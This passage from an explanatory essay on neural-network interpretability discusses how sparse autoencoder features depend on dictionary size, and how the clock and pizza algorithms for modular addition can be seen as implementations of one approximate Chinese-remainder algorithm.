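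Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which seem to describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits explanations that give the same predictions for every possible intervention, but it fits the XOR circuits less well, because two explanations that assign a step to different neurons may predict different results when someone changes one of those neurons.

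### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Explanations in terms of features raise the question of which features a network has. Single neurons are poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that describe the activity of a layer in another vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder turns the layer's activity x into a list of numbers f, most of which are 0, and then tries to reconstruct x from the list:

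f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are weights and constants that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a function that removes negative numbers. Each position in the list f is a *latent*, a candidate feature. Each latent has a direction, which is the pattern of activity that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

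The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes lists with many active latents. Researchers choose the strength of the penalty, λ, and the length of the list, called the *dictionary size*. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a true set of basic features. Such a set should be complete, so that nothing is missing, and atomic, so that no feature divides into others. The researchers trained eight autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two on another model, Gemma 2 2B.

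To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some latents made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained, but many improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 has nothing like it. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Overall error was still falling at the largest dictionary size.

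A larger dictionary is more complete, but its latents are often less basic. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can have a separate latent for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active latents favours the second dictionary, although it contains no new information.

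To test whether an autoencoder's latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It represented each direction as a combination of about 4 of 2,304 more basic directions. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included science, famous people, space, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

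The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts it found leave out much of the original directions. Even a good reconstruction would not show which description matters for the rest of the network's computation. Later layers might respond to Einstein differently from how they respond to science, fame and Germany separately, and only an intervention could settle that. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable advice, but it makes a dictionary a level of description that the researcher selects rather than a list of parts determined by the network.

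Researchers are still testing the method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy among the latents and finds that some have more than one meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the method with random baselines, the kind of control that revealed the problem with unrestricted mappings.

### One algorithm behind two for modular addition

The best evidence for a stable higher level comes from *modular addition*, in which numbers return to 0 on reaching a fixed limit n, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, n = 12, so 5 + 9 = 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first found two different algorithms for this task in 2023.

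Neel Nanda and colleagues found the first of these, now known as the *clock*, in small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models). The networks place each number on a circle and add the angles. On a clock face, for example, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. These add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where 2 is. The networks used several circles at once, each with its own *frequency*, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round it.

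Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that different training settings could produce another algorithm, the *pizza*, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 5 and 9 lies halfway from the centre towards 7. The average for 1 and 1 is at 1, on the opposite side. All pairs that add up to 2 have averages on the line from 1 to 7, so the line gives the answer. Pairs of opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10, are harder because their average is the centre, where all the lines cross. Other frequencies can help to separate such cases. Zhong's group also found both algorithms in the same network, which suggested that even so simple a task had no single right description.

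McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the *Chinese remainder theorem*. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, the sum 50 + 51 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 10, so 50 + 51 equals 10 modulo 91.

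This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but networks also learn modular addition when n is prime and has no such factors. McCracken's group explain this by the wave-like way in which neurons respond to numbers. A neuron with frequency f responds to the number a roughly as

cos(2πfa/n)

If n is 66 and f is 11, the wave repeats exactly every 6 steps, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. If n is 67, a prime, the wave completes only 66/67 of a turn in 6 steps, so the neuron responds most strongly to 0, a little less to 6, even less to 12, and so on. The paper calls such a group of numbers an *approximate coset*. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the correct answer is the number that the groups have in common.

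A network needs surprisingly few frequencies for this. If it has m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

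The researchers also tested the account by replacing neurons' responses with fitted waves, in networks with one to four layers and across a wide range of training settings. In networks without attention (the transformer component that combines information from different positions), they could replace every neuron in every layer and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, simple waves in the two inputs were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in the sum of the inputs.

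These replacements test conditional irrelevance fairly directly. Once the fitted waves are in place, a neuron's remaining irregularities make no difference to whether the network gets the right answer. Like linearity, the wave shape is an assumption about how the network represents numbers, but here the researchers tested the assumption by replacing the real responses with the waves. The abstract algorithm also improves on an explanation such as "the network uses either the clock or the pizza", because it identifies something that both have in common.

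It is unclear how far the claim extends. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for modular addition and for a related task, combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). The next year Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues regard that result as support for their algorithm, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, but they have not tested the many kinds of group between those of modular addition and permutations. They also cannot explain why adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own encoding of the inputs, reduces the number of frequencies from about n/2 to a handful.

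The two older algorithms, the clock and the pizza, still help explain things that the common algorithm does not. In a pizza network, the average of two points lies closer to the centre when the numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, so the signal at that frequency is weaker for those pairs. The clock adds angles instead, which avoids this weakness. The difference between the two can therefore help explain why a particular network is less certain about one sum than another, even if it is irrelevant to why networks add correctly.
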